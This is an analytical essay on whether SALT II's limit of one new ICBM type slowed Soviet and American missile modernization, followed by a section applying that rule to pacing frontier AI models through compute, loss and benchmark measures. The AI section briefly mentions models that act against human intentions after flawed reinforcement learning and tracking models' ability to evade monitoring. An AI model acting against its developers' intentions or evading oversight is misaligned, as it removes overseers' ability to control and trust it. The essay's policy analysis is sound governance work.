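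The SS-N-23 gained from the lack of a limit on submarine missiles, but showing that it also gained from the limit on ICBMs would require evidence that the Soviet government moved money or engineers to it from land-based missiles. The Soviet Union was building two new ICBMs in the same years, so it did not lack land-based projects.

The senators who wrote to Reagan in 1985 called the SS-N-23 a prohibited "heavy" submarine missile. The SS-19's throw-weight set the limit, and the SS-N-23's declared throw-weight was about two-thirds of that, so the senators were almost certainly wrong by that measure.

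### Cruise missiles

A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft, so the rules on new ballistic missiles did not apply to it. SALT II instead allowed no more than 20 long-range cruise missiles on each existing heavy bomber and an average of no more than 28 across all bombers that carried them. The protocol also banned both sides from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea until the end of 1981.

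The American programme for air-launched cruise missiles was well advanced before Carter signed the treaty. In 1978 the Pentagon finished the first phase, including seven test flights, of a study of how well the missiles could survive Soviet defences. Boeing and General Dynamics then competed for the production contract, each launching ten missiles from a B-52. The Pentagon planned to have the first squadron ready in December 1982 and to equip all 151 B-52Gs with 20 missiles each by 1990.

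That plan used the full allowance for each B-52. The options paper likewise gave a proposed new carrier aircraft 28 missiles, equal to the treaty's average. The treaty may have determined these loads, but American negotiators could also have chosen the limits to fit aircraft the Air Force was already considering.

For fiscal year 1981 the Pentagon proposed $679.5 million to develop and buy cruise missiles, almost 19 times its request for Trident II research. The limit on ICBMs is unlikely to explain the difference, because all five programmes in the options paper included at least 3,000 cruise missiles, whether or not the United States built a new ICBM.

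Cruise missiles could also have done some of the work for which the Air Force wanted the MX. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that 2,800 cruise missiles, fired in pairs at the ICBMs the Soviet Union had held back after a first strike, would leave fewer than 150 of those ICBMs. It assumed that 85 percent of the cruise missiles would work and that 85 percent of those would get through Soviet defences. Adding enough cruise missiles and aircraft would cost $14.3 billion through 2000, compared with $25.2 billion for the MX.

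The drawback was that a bomber needed several hours to reach the Soviet Union, so the Soviet government could launch its remaining ICBMs before the cruise missiles arrived. The delay also made cruise missiles a poor weapon for a surprise attack, so some analysts thought them less likely than the MX to tempt either side to strike first.

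## Whether the allowance slowed missile modernization

In his annual report to Congress in January 1979, five months before the signing, Harold Brown wrote that the Soviet Union was developing four new-generation ICBMs, "some of which are probably modifications of existing ones" (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*, 1979). If "some" meant at least two, Brown expected no more than two new types. By the end of 1985, when the treaty was due to expire, the Soviet Union had flown the SS-24 and the SS-25, very probably a second new type. It had therefore tested about as many new types as the Pentagon expected before the treaty was signed.

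Cyrus Vance gave a higher forecast in his Senate testimony on 9 July 1979. He said that, judging by past experience, the Soviet Union could acquire "several entirely new types" of land-based missile by 1985, and that the treaty limited it to one. His testimony appears in Barlow's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979), a Heritage Foundation collection of quotations from both sides. Vance had some grounds for his forecast, because the Soviet Union had begun deploying a generation of four ICBMs in 1974.

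The rule may have prevented one or more new Soviet missiles if Vance was right about a world without the treaty, but it prevented none if Brown was right. Brown's figure is the better starting point because it covered programmes already under way, while Vance assumed the pace of the 1970s would continue. But Brown's figure may reflect the coming treaty. In July 1978 Gromyko had offered to accept a limit of one new ICBM, so by January 1979 Soviet designers may have been planning some missiles as modifications because they expected the rule.

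In 1979 the United States planned one new ICBM, the MX, and that was the only new one it had flight-tested when SALT II expired. The second, Midgetman, first flew in 1989, and the Carter administration had not been planning it.

### Forecasts for the rest of the Soviet force

Supporters of the treaty also predicted how many launchers and warheads the Soviet Union would have without SALT II. These forecasts show how far to trust such American estimates, and which of the treaty's limits mattered.

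| Soviet forces in 1985 | Forecast without the treaty | Forecast or limit with it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New types of ICBM flown | "Several" (Vance) | 1 | 2, counting the SS-25 |
| Launchers and bombers | 3,000 (Vance) | 2,250 | 2,522 to 2,544, by a secret American estimate |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | More than 1,100 (Seignious); about 900 at most (Lehman) | 820 | 818 |
| Warheads accurate enough to destroy silos | 10,000 (Brown) | 6,000 | About 5,500 on improved ICBMs in 1984 |

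George Seignious, who had succeeded Warnke as director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, disagreed with John Lehman, a former deputy director who opposed the treaty. In a reversal of the usual roles, supporters of arms control warned of an enormous Soviet buildup if the treaty failed, while Lehman thought Soviet forces would grow only slightly more without it.

The best evidence that SALT II restrained anything is that the Soviet Union stopped at 818 MIRVed launchers, two short of the ceiling. Doty (1975) predicted this pattern in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, after the two governments first agreed on overall ceilings in 1974. He wrote that the ceilings were high enough for most planned weapons to go ahead and would constrain each country only once it reached them. But this ceiling applied to launchers rather than new missile types, and the Soviet Union came close to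 it with the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, all of which had flown before the cut-off date.

It is harder to say how large a buildup the ceiling prevented. American intelligence had already overestimated the pace of deployment. CIA's *The President's Daily Brief 24 November 1975* (1975) predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 900 of its latest ICBMs in about 1980, most of them with MIRVs. The Soviet Union declared 608 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs in June 1979 and had only 818 six years later. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, says that analysts generally hedged towards the most plausible worst case because they thought it safer to overestimate a threat than to miss one. Officials defending the treaty also had a political reason to use the higher numbers. Lehman's figure of 900 may therefore be closer to the truth than Seignious's 1,100.

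*Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel* (Kaiser, 1979), in the Washington Post, reports the warhead forecasts that Brown gave the Senate Armed Services Committee on 23 July 1979. Brown expected 13,000 to 18,000 Soviet nuclear weapons by 1985 without the treaty and 9,500 with it. His narrower forecast was 10,000 warheads that could destroy silos, and the Soviet Union could have come close to that number without any new type of missile. At the treaty's limits of ten, six and four warheads per missile, the Soviet force of 1985 could carry 5,840. Had the Soviet Union built 1,100 launchers in the same proportions, they could have carried about 7,850. If each SS-18 had also carried fourteen warheads, the total would have been about 9,500.

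### The argument in the Senate

Senator Gary Hart, who supported the treaty, asked Brown for these figures. He then challenged the critics on the committee to show how rejecting SALT II would reduce the Soviet threat, or to name an American programme that the treaty prohibited. According to Kaiser, they declined and turned to particular provisions they thought unfair.

Hart's challenge was a strong argument for ratification, but it gave little support to the idea that the treaty slowed modernization. If the treaty prohibited no planned American programme, it could not have slowed one. Brown had made much the same point to the Foreign Relations Committee on 9 July, saying that the United States could develop, test and deploy its cruise missiles, Trident and the MX "in the fashion, and on the schedule that we have planned". The only change he mentioned was adding visible features to cruise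 missiles and their aircraft so that the Soviet Union could count them.

Several critics raised this point. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, argued that years of talks had traded marginal changes in a large Soviet programme for marginal changes in a much smaller American one. The strategist Colin Gray doubted that the Soviet Union would accept limits that significantly affected its plans unless it saw a severe agreement as its least bad choice. The Heritage Foundation thought the Soviet Union had used SALT I to legitimize a buildup it had already begun, and expected it to use SALT II the same way.

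Liberals had a related complaint. In March 1979 the Federation of American Scientists warned that Soviet missiles would threaten American silos during the treaty's term, and that the MX would then threaten Soviet ones. It wanted both countries to consider phasing out their land-based missiles.

Officials replied to both groups that arms control had to proceed step by step, with deeper cuts to follow in SALT III, according to the newspaper report *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*. Edward Rowny, a retired general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, rejected that reasoning. In an Army oral history, he compares the treaty to taking one step into a chasm that takes two steps to cross. Later events supported his view, since SALT III never took place and the two governments had deployed the MX, SS-24 and SS-25 by the time they signed START in 1991.

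Supporters had a better case on warheads. At the July hearing, Senator Henry Jackson complained that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep its large lead in throw-weight, and compared the two forces to a team of giants and a team of dwarfs. Brown replied that the match would still be fair if the dwarfs were as strong and agile as the giants. Senator John Culver made the more useful point that the limits on reentry vehicles kept the Soviet Union from exploiting the size of its rockets.

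Rowny thought throw-weight mattered for accuracy too, because a bigger payload left room for better gyroscopes and guidance. But the MX was considerably more accurate than the SS-18, with less than half its throw-weight.

### Accuracy, verification and prediction

The critics' strongest argument was that the treaty did not limit missile accuracy. In April 1979, people who had worked on the latest secret intelligence estimate told Armed Forces Journal International that American silos were becoming vulnerable sooner than expected. The magazine's *Grim New Intelligence Assessment Released on USSR Strategic Arms* (1979) attributes this to Soviet missiles becoming more accurate and each carrying more warheads.

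Nitze predicted that even with the treaty, Soviet weapons' ability to destroy hardened targets would grow tenfold between 1978 and the end of 1985, while the number of Soviet warheads doubled. The Soviet papers that Podvig used suggest a smaller gain. Each warhead on the improved SS-18 and SS-19 was roughly two to four times as effective against a silo as its predecessor, so doubling the number of warheads would make the force about four to eight times as effective. Nitze's figure was probably too high, but he was right that the threat to silos would grow severalfold within the treaty's terms.

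Eugene Rostow, a former State Department official, argued that limits on numbers would push the Soviet Union to compete on quality. But the main improvements of this period came too early to fit his argument, because the more accurate SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had flown before the two governments agreed on the limit of one new ICBM per side.

Both sides of the verification debate could later claim to have been right. The military strategist Edward Luttwak argued that the United States could count large fixed objects such as silos but could be sure of almost nothing else. Nitze told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the treaty's definitions were too imprecise to show what it permitted. Seignious replied that the United States could detect any violation serious enough to matter militarily. Barry Goldwater, a Republican on the Intelligence Committee who was pressing Brown on other parts of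 the treaty, said in July that he no longer saw verification as a major problem.

Brown had told reporters in April that the principal problem would be establishing the characteristics of new and modified Soviet missiles, according to The New York Times. This problem arose with the SS-25. In early 1983, the Director of Central Intelligence could report that the Soviet Union had tested both a medium-sized and a small solid-fuel ICBM, only months after their first flights. Seignious was therefore right about detection. But without agreed weights for the SS-13, the United States could not prove what kind of missile it had detected, as Nitze had feared.

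Carter also argued that the treaty would make American defence planning more effective by helping to define future threats. Brown's forecast of 6,000 accurate warheads under the treaty is some evidence for this. It was close to the actual figure, which would have been much harder to predict if the Soviet Union had been free to add launchers and put more warheads on each missile. The limit on new types contributed little to that forecast. It also did not help American analysts predict timing or accuracy. They expected the SS-24 in silos three years too early and overestimated the accuracy of Soviet guidance.

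### Other reasons for the pace of modernization

SALT II's term was short compared with the time it took to develop a missile. The SS-25 first flew about seven years after work on it began, and the SS-24 about six years after the Soviet government ordered full-scale development. At that pace, a missile begun at the signing would have first flown between mid-1985 and mid-1986, around or after the treaty's expiry. So in practice, the one-missile limit could stop only Soviet missiles that were already in development in 1979.

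The limit did not stop engineers from preparing later missiles. *Outlasting SALT* (1979), a RAND Corporation report, recommended that the United States do this through a research programme that would create new options while staying within SALT II.

If the rule had been holding back many finished designs, several should have flown soon after it lapsed, but no evidence suggests that they did. The Soviet Union deployed no third new type in the 1980s, and the treaty had not set Midgetman's schedule. CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) predicted that new and improved systems would replace nearly all deployed Soviet intercontinental forces within a decade, but most of these systems were already in production or flight-testing while SALT II was in effect. The comparison is imperfect because economic trouble and the START talks could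 also have discouraged new missiles in the late 1980s.

Critics of the treaty unintentionally gave reasons to think that money would have limited the number of new ICBMs even without the rule. Lehman cited a CIA forecast that defence would take 11 to 13 percent of Soviet national output with or without SALT. The Coalition for Peace Through Strength, a lobbying group, doubted that the Soviet Union could do much more without intolerable damage to its economy.

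The Soviet government also had strong reasons to keep modernizing its missiles. A National Intelligence Council paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* estimates that ballistic missiles carried well over 90 percent of Soviet intercontinental nuclear weapons, and lists bureaucratic and personal as well as military motives for keeping them. A speaker in *Reflections The SALT Process* believed that the Soviet Union would have rejected any proposal that denied it the right to modernize its ICBMs. Gromyko's 1978 offer to ban all new types seems to contradict this, but under the looser Soviet definition of a new type, many upgrades could have continued as modifications.

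SALT II had some effect even though it was never ratified. In February 1979 the Federation of American Scientists predicted that even if the Senate voted the treaty down, both governments might tacitly follow its guidelines for a time, as they were doing with an unratified treaty on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union did stay within the ceiling on MIRVed ICBMs, which the United States could check by counting silos. But it never made the cut to 2,250 launchers and bombers that a ratified treaty would have required, and it went ahead with the SS-25. It kept most closely to limits that were easy to verify and did not require it to give up weapons it already had.

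In *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, Holmes (1985), a Heritage Foundation analyst, calculated that the United States would have to dismantle missiles carrying between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads by 1991 to stay within the treaty's ceilings. Holmes suggested responding to Soviet violations with more Minuteman IIIs, more B-1B bombers and faster work on Trident II. Holmes did not propose a second new ICBM, which suggests that even some of the treaty's opponents did not regard the rule on new types as much of a burden.

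SALT II had little to do with two of the largest gaps between plans and results. Test failures helped delay the SS-24, and Congress limited the MX force to a quarter of the size Carter had wanted.

### Grading the effects

The rule almost certainly did not reduce the number of new American ICBMs flown by 1986, since the United States had only one ready to fly. It most likely prevented no new Soviet type either, because the Soviet Union flew as many as Brown had suggested were in development. It may have prevented one if Soviet planners, anticipating the treaty, dropped a design or turned it into a modification. Confidence in the Soviet conclusion can only be moderate while it is unclear which four missiles Brown meant.

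The limit of one new ICBM probably helped the full-sized MX win over a smaller missile, so in the United States it may have had the opposite of its intended effect on missile size. Confidence in this judgement is moderate. The evidence does not show whether the treaty or the existing silos kept the SS-24's weight down.

As far as the evidence shows, both countries kept to the limits on warheads per missile. It is much less certain that the limits changed their plans. The United States had no plans to add warheads to the Minuteman III. The Soviet Union had a stronger reason to add them to the SS-18, and in 1979 it was reasonable for Americans to fear that the missile would carry fourteen. But the Soviet papers list no such version, so the claim that the treaty prevented one deserves only low to moderate confidence. If the treaty did prevent one, the separate limit on existing missiles was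 mostly responsible.

The most certain judgement is that the rule had no visible effect on missile accuracy, which was not among the criteria for a new type of ICBM.

The rule probably did not delay the MX, SS-24 or Midgetman. Confidence is high for the MX and Midgetman, whose schedules are well documented, and somewhat lower for the SS-24. The SS-25 is the one missile the rule would probably have delayed, by about three years, if the Soviet Union had accepted that it was a second new type.

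## What the same rule would mean for new AI models

In late 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, called for limits on how quickly they and their rivals build more capable models. A limit on new models needs a way to tell a new model from an improved old one, which is the problem SALT II's negotiators tried to solve for missiles. No published proposal appears to apply the treaty's rule on new types to AI, so the comparison here is original. The closest published work, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, instead uses arms-control research to examine what the parties to an AI agreement would have to observe and reveal. It describes the analogy as "methodological, not strategic".

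At least one current proposal depends on what counts as new. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law to stop AI models from building their own successors without human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. The law would have to define that phrase, or each company would decide for itself when the wait applied.

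Developers train a large language model in two steps. In pretraining, they produce a base model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In post-training, they change the base model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems or writing programs that work.

### What to measure

SALT II used measurements that the other side could estimate from outside. For AI models, the main candidates are training compute, pretraining loss and the score on a benchmark index.

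Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like launch-weight, it measures size rather than performance. An auditor can calculate training compute from which chips a company used and for how long. Suppose 25,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, so they take ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

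Even this measure needs a careful definition. Chips do arithmetic much faster when the numbers are less precise. A rule would have to specify how to count operations at different levels of precision, just as SALT II had to specify which parts of a missile counted toward its throw-weight.

The bigger problem is that better training methods get more out of the same compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

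According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, the figure covers post-training as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, a limit of 10^26 operations would not have affected most of that year's Claude models.

Pretraining loss is harder to calculate but takes better algorithms into account. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. If p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first fragment that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for n fragments, then:

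loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37 percent, and a loss of 0.80 means about 45 percent.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that developers adopt loss as a shared measure, and published OpenAI's own figures. As Kaplan summarizes the plan, each company could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The plan resembles SALT II's ban on missiles bigger than the SS-18 more than its rule on new types, because it compares a model with a fixed figure rather than with an older model.

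Overfeed.news' summary of the post, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That forecast would give negotiators a natural place to set a limit, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in response to the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

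Kaplan supports the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, sets them out with figures.

Loss does not reflect the effects of post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The five percent test similarly did not cover missile accuracy.

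Developers may also be able to evade the limit by adjusting how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model any less capable. SALT II had a similar weakness, because it measured a missile's throw-weight by the payload on board and not by the most the missile could lift.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan has a commercial interest in how any limit works, but the point about post-training is well supported because the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 uses losses that OpenAI itself published.

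Losses are also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that models break text into different fragments and train on different data, and both affect the score. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that OpenAI's test text came from its own codebase. A rival could not take that test without seeing OpenAI's code. An agreement would need a neutral party to write a common test and keep it secret so that no company could train on it.

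A benchmark index tests the finished model, so it avoids the main weakness of loss as a measure. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and describes the absolute values as meaningless. Scores can shift slightly when the group adds new results, even for models whose results have not changed. A specialized model can also score low while being very capable in its field, so a company might build a dangerous hacking model whose score showed little advance.

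The index has a margin of error too. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of about 147, with a 90 percent range of 145.3 to 148.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that some of the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to test.

An AI rule could combine several measurements, as SALT II did. It might count a model as new if its compute, its loss or its score after post-training differed by more than a set amount from every older model. Kaplan likewise wants to track loss, capability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Such a test would have classed o1 as new. But each added measure makes an ordinary update more likely to count as new, and an allowance of one model would then run out almost immediately.

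### How large a margin

Existing rules and drafts use much wider margins than five percent, or avoid the comparison. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25.

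The Commission wrote its guidelines to settle who has legal duties for a model, not to slow anyone down. Under the same guidelines, a model that its original developer trains further is still the same model, however much the training changes it. This rule would be a very weak limit on new models, since OpenAI could have improved one base model for years without the result ever counting as new.

Scher and colleagues proposed a stricter approach in a 2025 draft international agreement. It caps training at 10^24 operations and post-training separately at 10^23. The separate cap prevents developers from using unlimited compute for reinforcement learning on an existing model. Because the caps apply to every model, inspectors do not have to decide whether a model is new, but they must judge when a series of post-training runs adds up to one large run.

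None of these figures stays meaningful for long if training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers get the same result with one-sixth of the compute a year later. The time it takes for a fixed amount of compute to become five percent more effective is:

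365 days × log 1.05 ÷ log 6 ≈ 10 days

If two companies train models with identical compute and one starts ten days later with the latest methods, its model gains as much as it would from using the full five percent margin. In practice, improvements arrive unevenly, and a single discovery may equal months of average progress. A given missile launch-weight meant the same in 1985 as in 1979, but a year of progress in training methods makes 10^26 operations six times as effective. To keep the effect of a compute limit steady, its managers would have to lower the limit from 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

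A margin on loss would last longer, but it is hard to predict how long. A 5 percent margin on a loss of 0.80 is 0.04. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year. Negotiators who chose their margin in 2025 would have expected it to cover nearly two years of progress, but it would have covered about three months.

The rule would also have to specify which number the percentage applies to. Researchers often use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. When loss falls by five percent, from 0.80 to 0.76, perplexity falls by only 3.9 percent, from about 2.23 to 2.14. Because some text is impossible to predict, loss can never reach zero. If 0.50 of the 0.80 were unavoidable, the same drop of 0.04 would remove 13 percent of the loss that developers can reduce.

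A percentage of a benchmark index is meaningless because the index has no true zero. Similarly, a temperature rise from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius looks like five percent, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 68 to 69.8, looks like 2.6 percent. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index only because Epoch AI chose that number, and five percent of it is 7.5 points. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, the gap between them would have been the same 20 points, but five percent of GPT-5's score would have been 2.5 points.

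The table shows how long AI models would take to improve by each margin at the recent rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, frontier models' scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

| Margin | Assumed rate of progress | Time to gain as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of training compute | Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 10 days |
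| One-third of training compute | Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 2 months |
| 5 percent of a loss of 0.80 | 0.022 a year, as in 2022 to early 2026 | 22 months |
| 5 percent of a loss of 0.80 | 0.156 a year, as since February 2026 | 3 months |
| 5 percent of GPT-5's index score of 150 | 14 points a year | 6 months |
| 5 percent of the same score on a scale 100 points lower | 14 points a year | 2 months |

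A rule could instead use a difference in points, which would not depend on where the index sets its zero. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to models completing tasks twice as long. That is a large step in ability, but at the recent rate, frontier models gain five points in only about four months.

### How developers might respond

The American experience with the MX suggests that a company would use its one allowance on the largest model the rule permitted. If the rule limited compute, every leading company would probably train up to the limit, including those that would otherwise have built a cheaper model. A limit on loss would have a similar effect, because developers can usually predict a run's final loss from smaller runs and could plan to finish just inside the limit.

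If the rule also restricted decreases in size, as SALT II did, it would discourage companies from making the small, cheap versions that they often release alongside a large model. Restricting only increases might be better, but the rule would then not cover a small model that performed as well as a large one because of better training.

AI companies could present a new model as an upgrade more easily than the Soviet Union could with the SS-25. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A five percent test on loss alone might therefore have let OpenAI call GPT-5.2 a modified GPT-4, even though the two differed enormously in what they could do. Companies can also resume pretraining an existing model on more text. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic do this, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.2,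 the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December, is Fable 5.0 with extra training. Compute, loss and ability all change gradually during such training, so there is no obvious moment when the old model becomes a new one.

A fixed cut-off date like the treaty's would help prevent companies from avoiding the limit through a series of small improvements. Without one, a company could release a four-point improvement every few months under a five-point rule and never use its allowance. A company with many old models would also have more baselines to choose from when claiming that a release was only a modification, as the Soviet Union did with its larger collection of ICBMs.

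Developers would also put more effort into whatever the rule left out, as both countries did with missile accuracy. Even if the rule covered all training, they could improve the software around the model or let the model spend longer on each problem. The definitions in another draft treaty, *Article II*, count post-training as a method of creating frontier models but exclude anything that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts. That boundary is clear, but developers could still do a good deal without changing the parameters.

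Waiting for the rule to expire would be easier for an AI company than it was for a missile designer. SALT II was due to last six and a half years, about as long as it took to develop one ICBM. A limit of the same length that began in June 2020, when OpenAI first offered customers access to GPT-3, would have lasted until December 2026, and OpenAI could have introduced only one new model in that time. No company would accept such a long limit, so a realistic agreement would probably last months or a few years, and a company could spend that time preparing for it to expire.

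Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, warns that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods, then train a much stronger model with no more compute than before as soon as the limit lapsed. SALT II also left design work unrestricted, but missile designers still had to build and fly what they designed. Pachocki's plan avoids a fixed expiry date by tying each limit to a safety milestone. But a company eager to move on would have a reason to declare the milestone met, unless someone else decided whether it had been.

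### What could replace the flight test

SALT II's restriction began at a missile's first flight, which engineers could not avoid and satellites could see. A training run, by contrast, takes place inside a data centre, where an outsider would struggle to tell it from other heavy use of the same chips. Developers can test the finished model in private as often as they like.

Public release is the easiest event to observe, but it comes too late, because an unreleased model, unlike an undeployed missile, can help design its successor by writing code and running experiments. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, identifies three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2.

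The start of pretraining is another possibility. It requires a large block of chips and a company's decision to begin. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

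The pause may delay dangerous capabilities very little, though. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median delay of only two or three days if research continues. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks its computer model slightly underestimates the effect.

The best stand-in may be the first time a company uses a model to improve other models, which is the event Amodei's waiting period covers. Anthropic has also promised to try a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and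 would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to models that counted as new, a company could keep its improvements below the threshold and use them immediately.

Comparing each model with a company's earlier ones would remove the need to define what counts as a new model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a rule that lets a company use models for AI research only if they are no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier. Under a three-month lag, a company in June could use models as capable as its best in March. The rule would still require a measure of capability, but a company could not escape the delay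 by calling a model an upgrade. The post compares this rule with a cap on the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, and finds the cap about as good or slightly better. It suggests that the best policy, leaving politics aside, would combine the two.

Inspectors would have to see the company's own records to verify a new model's first use, because they could not detect it from outside the way the United States tracked Soviet launches by radar. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about internal use depends on tracking compute, because a company could break the rule using chips that nobody monitored.

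### A state's allowance or a company's

SALT II gave its allowances to governments, and Soviet leaders could choose between rival design bureaus. If the American government had a single allowance for AI, it would have to choose among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, which are privately owned and spending heavily to overtake each other. It could sell the allowance, rotate it or make the companies build a model together. Each option would give the government much more control over the industry than the limits companies are proposing for themselves.

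Giving every company an allowance would avoid that choice but would favour the country with the most companies. A company could gain another allowance by founding or buying a second developer, so the rule would have to treat businesses under common ownership as one. It would also have to cover models that one company develops and another modifies, because some developers let anyone download their models, and a company could claim one of these as the basis for its own "upgrade".

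Pachocki's limits would apply company by company, with no government involved, which makes them quicker to adopt and easier to abandon. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading developers can alter global security faster than states can write regulations. If this is right, an agreement between governments that left companies free between negotiating rounds would often be out of date before it took effect.

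*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with American regulation and expanding it into an international agreement. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. But Lifland later wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An American limit lasting many years would therefore need Chinese agreement.

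Giving the two countries equal allowances would favour whichever country or company was ahead when the rule began, as the freeze on ICBMs that Gromyko offered in 1978 would have favoured the side that was ahead. Those behind would want time to catch up first.

### What is easier and harder to check than in 1979

AI developers could settle some disputes like the one the two governments failed to resolve over the SS-25. The United States could not measure the SS-13 again, but a company can keep an old model and run it beside the new one on the same test. An agreement could require developers to store a copy of every model that existed at the cut-off date. Inspectors could then check a disputed baseline in an afternoon, provided they could be sure they had the right copy.

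SALT II allowed no inspectors inside factories. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who come from outside organizations and have roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says these evaluators will monitor figures including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic is applying this arrangement to itself, but a government could not assume that a hostile state would allow the same.

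Computers also keep records automatically, which missile factories did not. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, including the owner, chip type, time, and code or data involved. The company would convert different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose, and an outside auditor would check the totals. In the paper's example of a company under no limit, 64 percent of compute goes into making models more capable and 19 percent into serving customers. Each company would publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability research.

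Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes, chips outside the monitored system and research that a company misclassifies. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be enough to detect a large diversion of compute. But if the error for a single training run were that large, auditors could not enforce a 5 percent margin.

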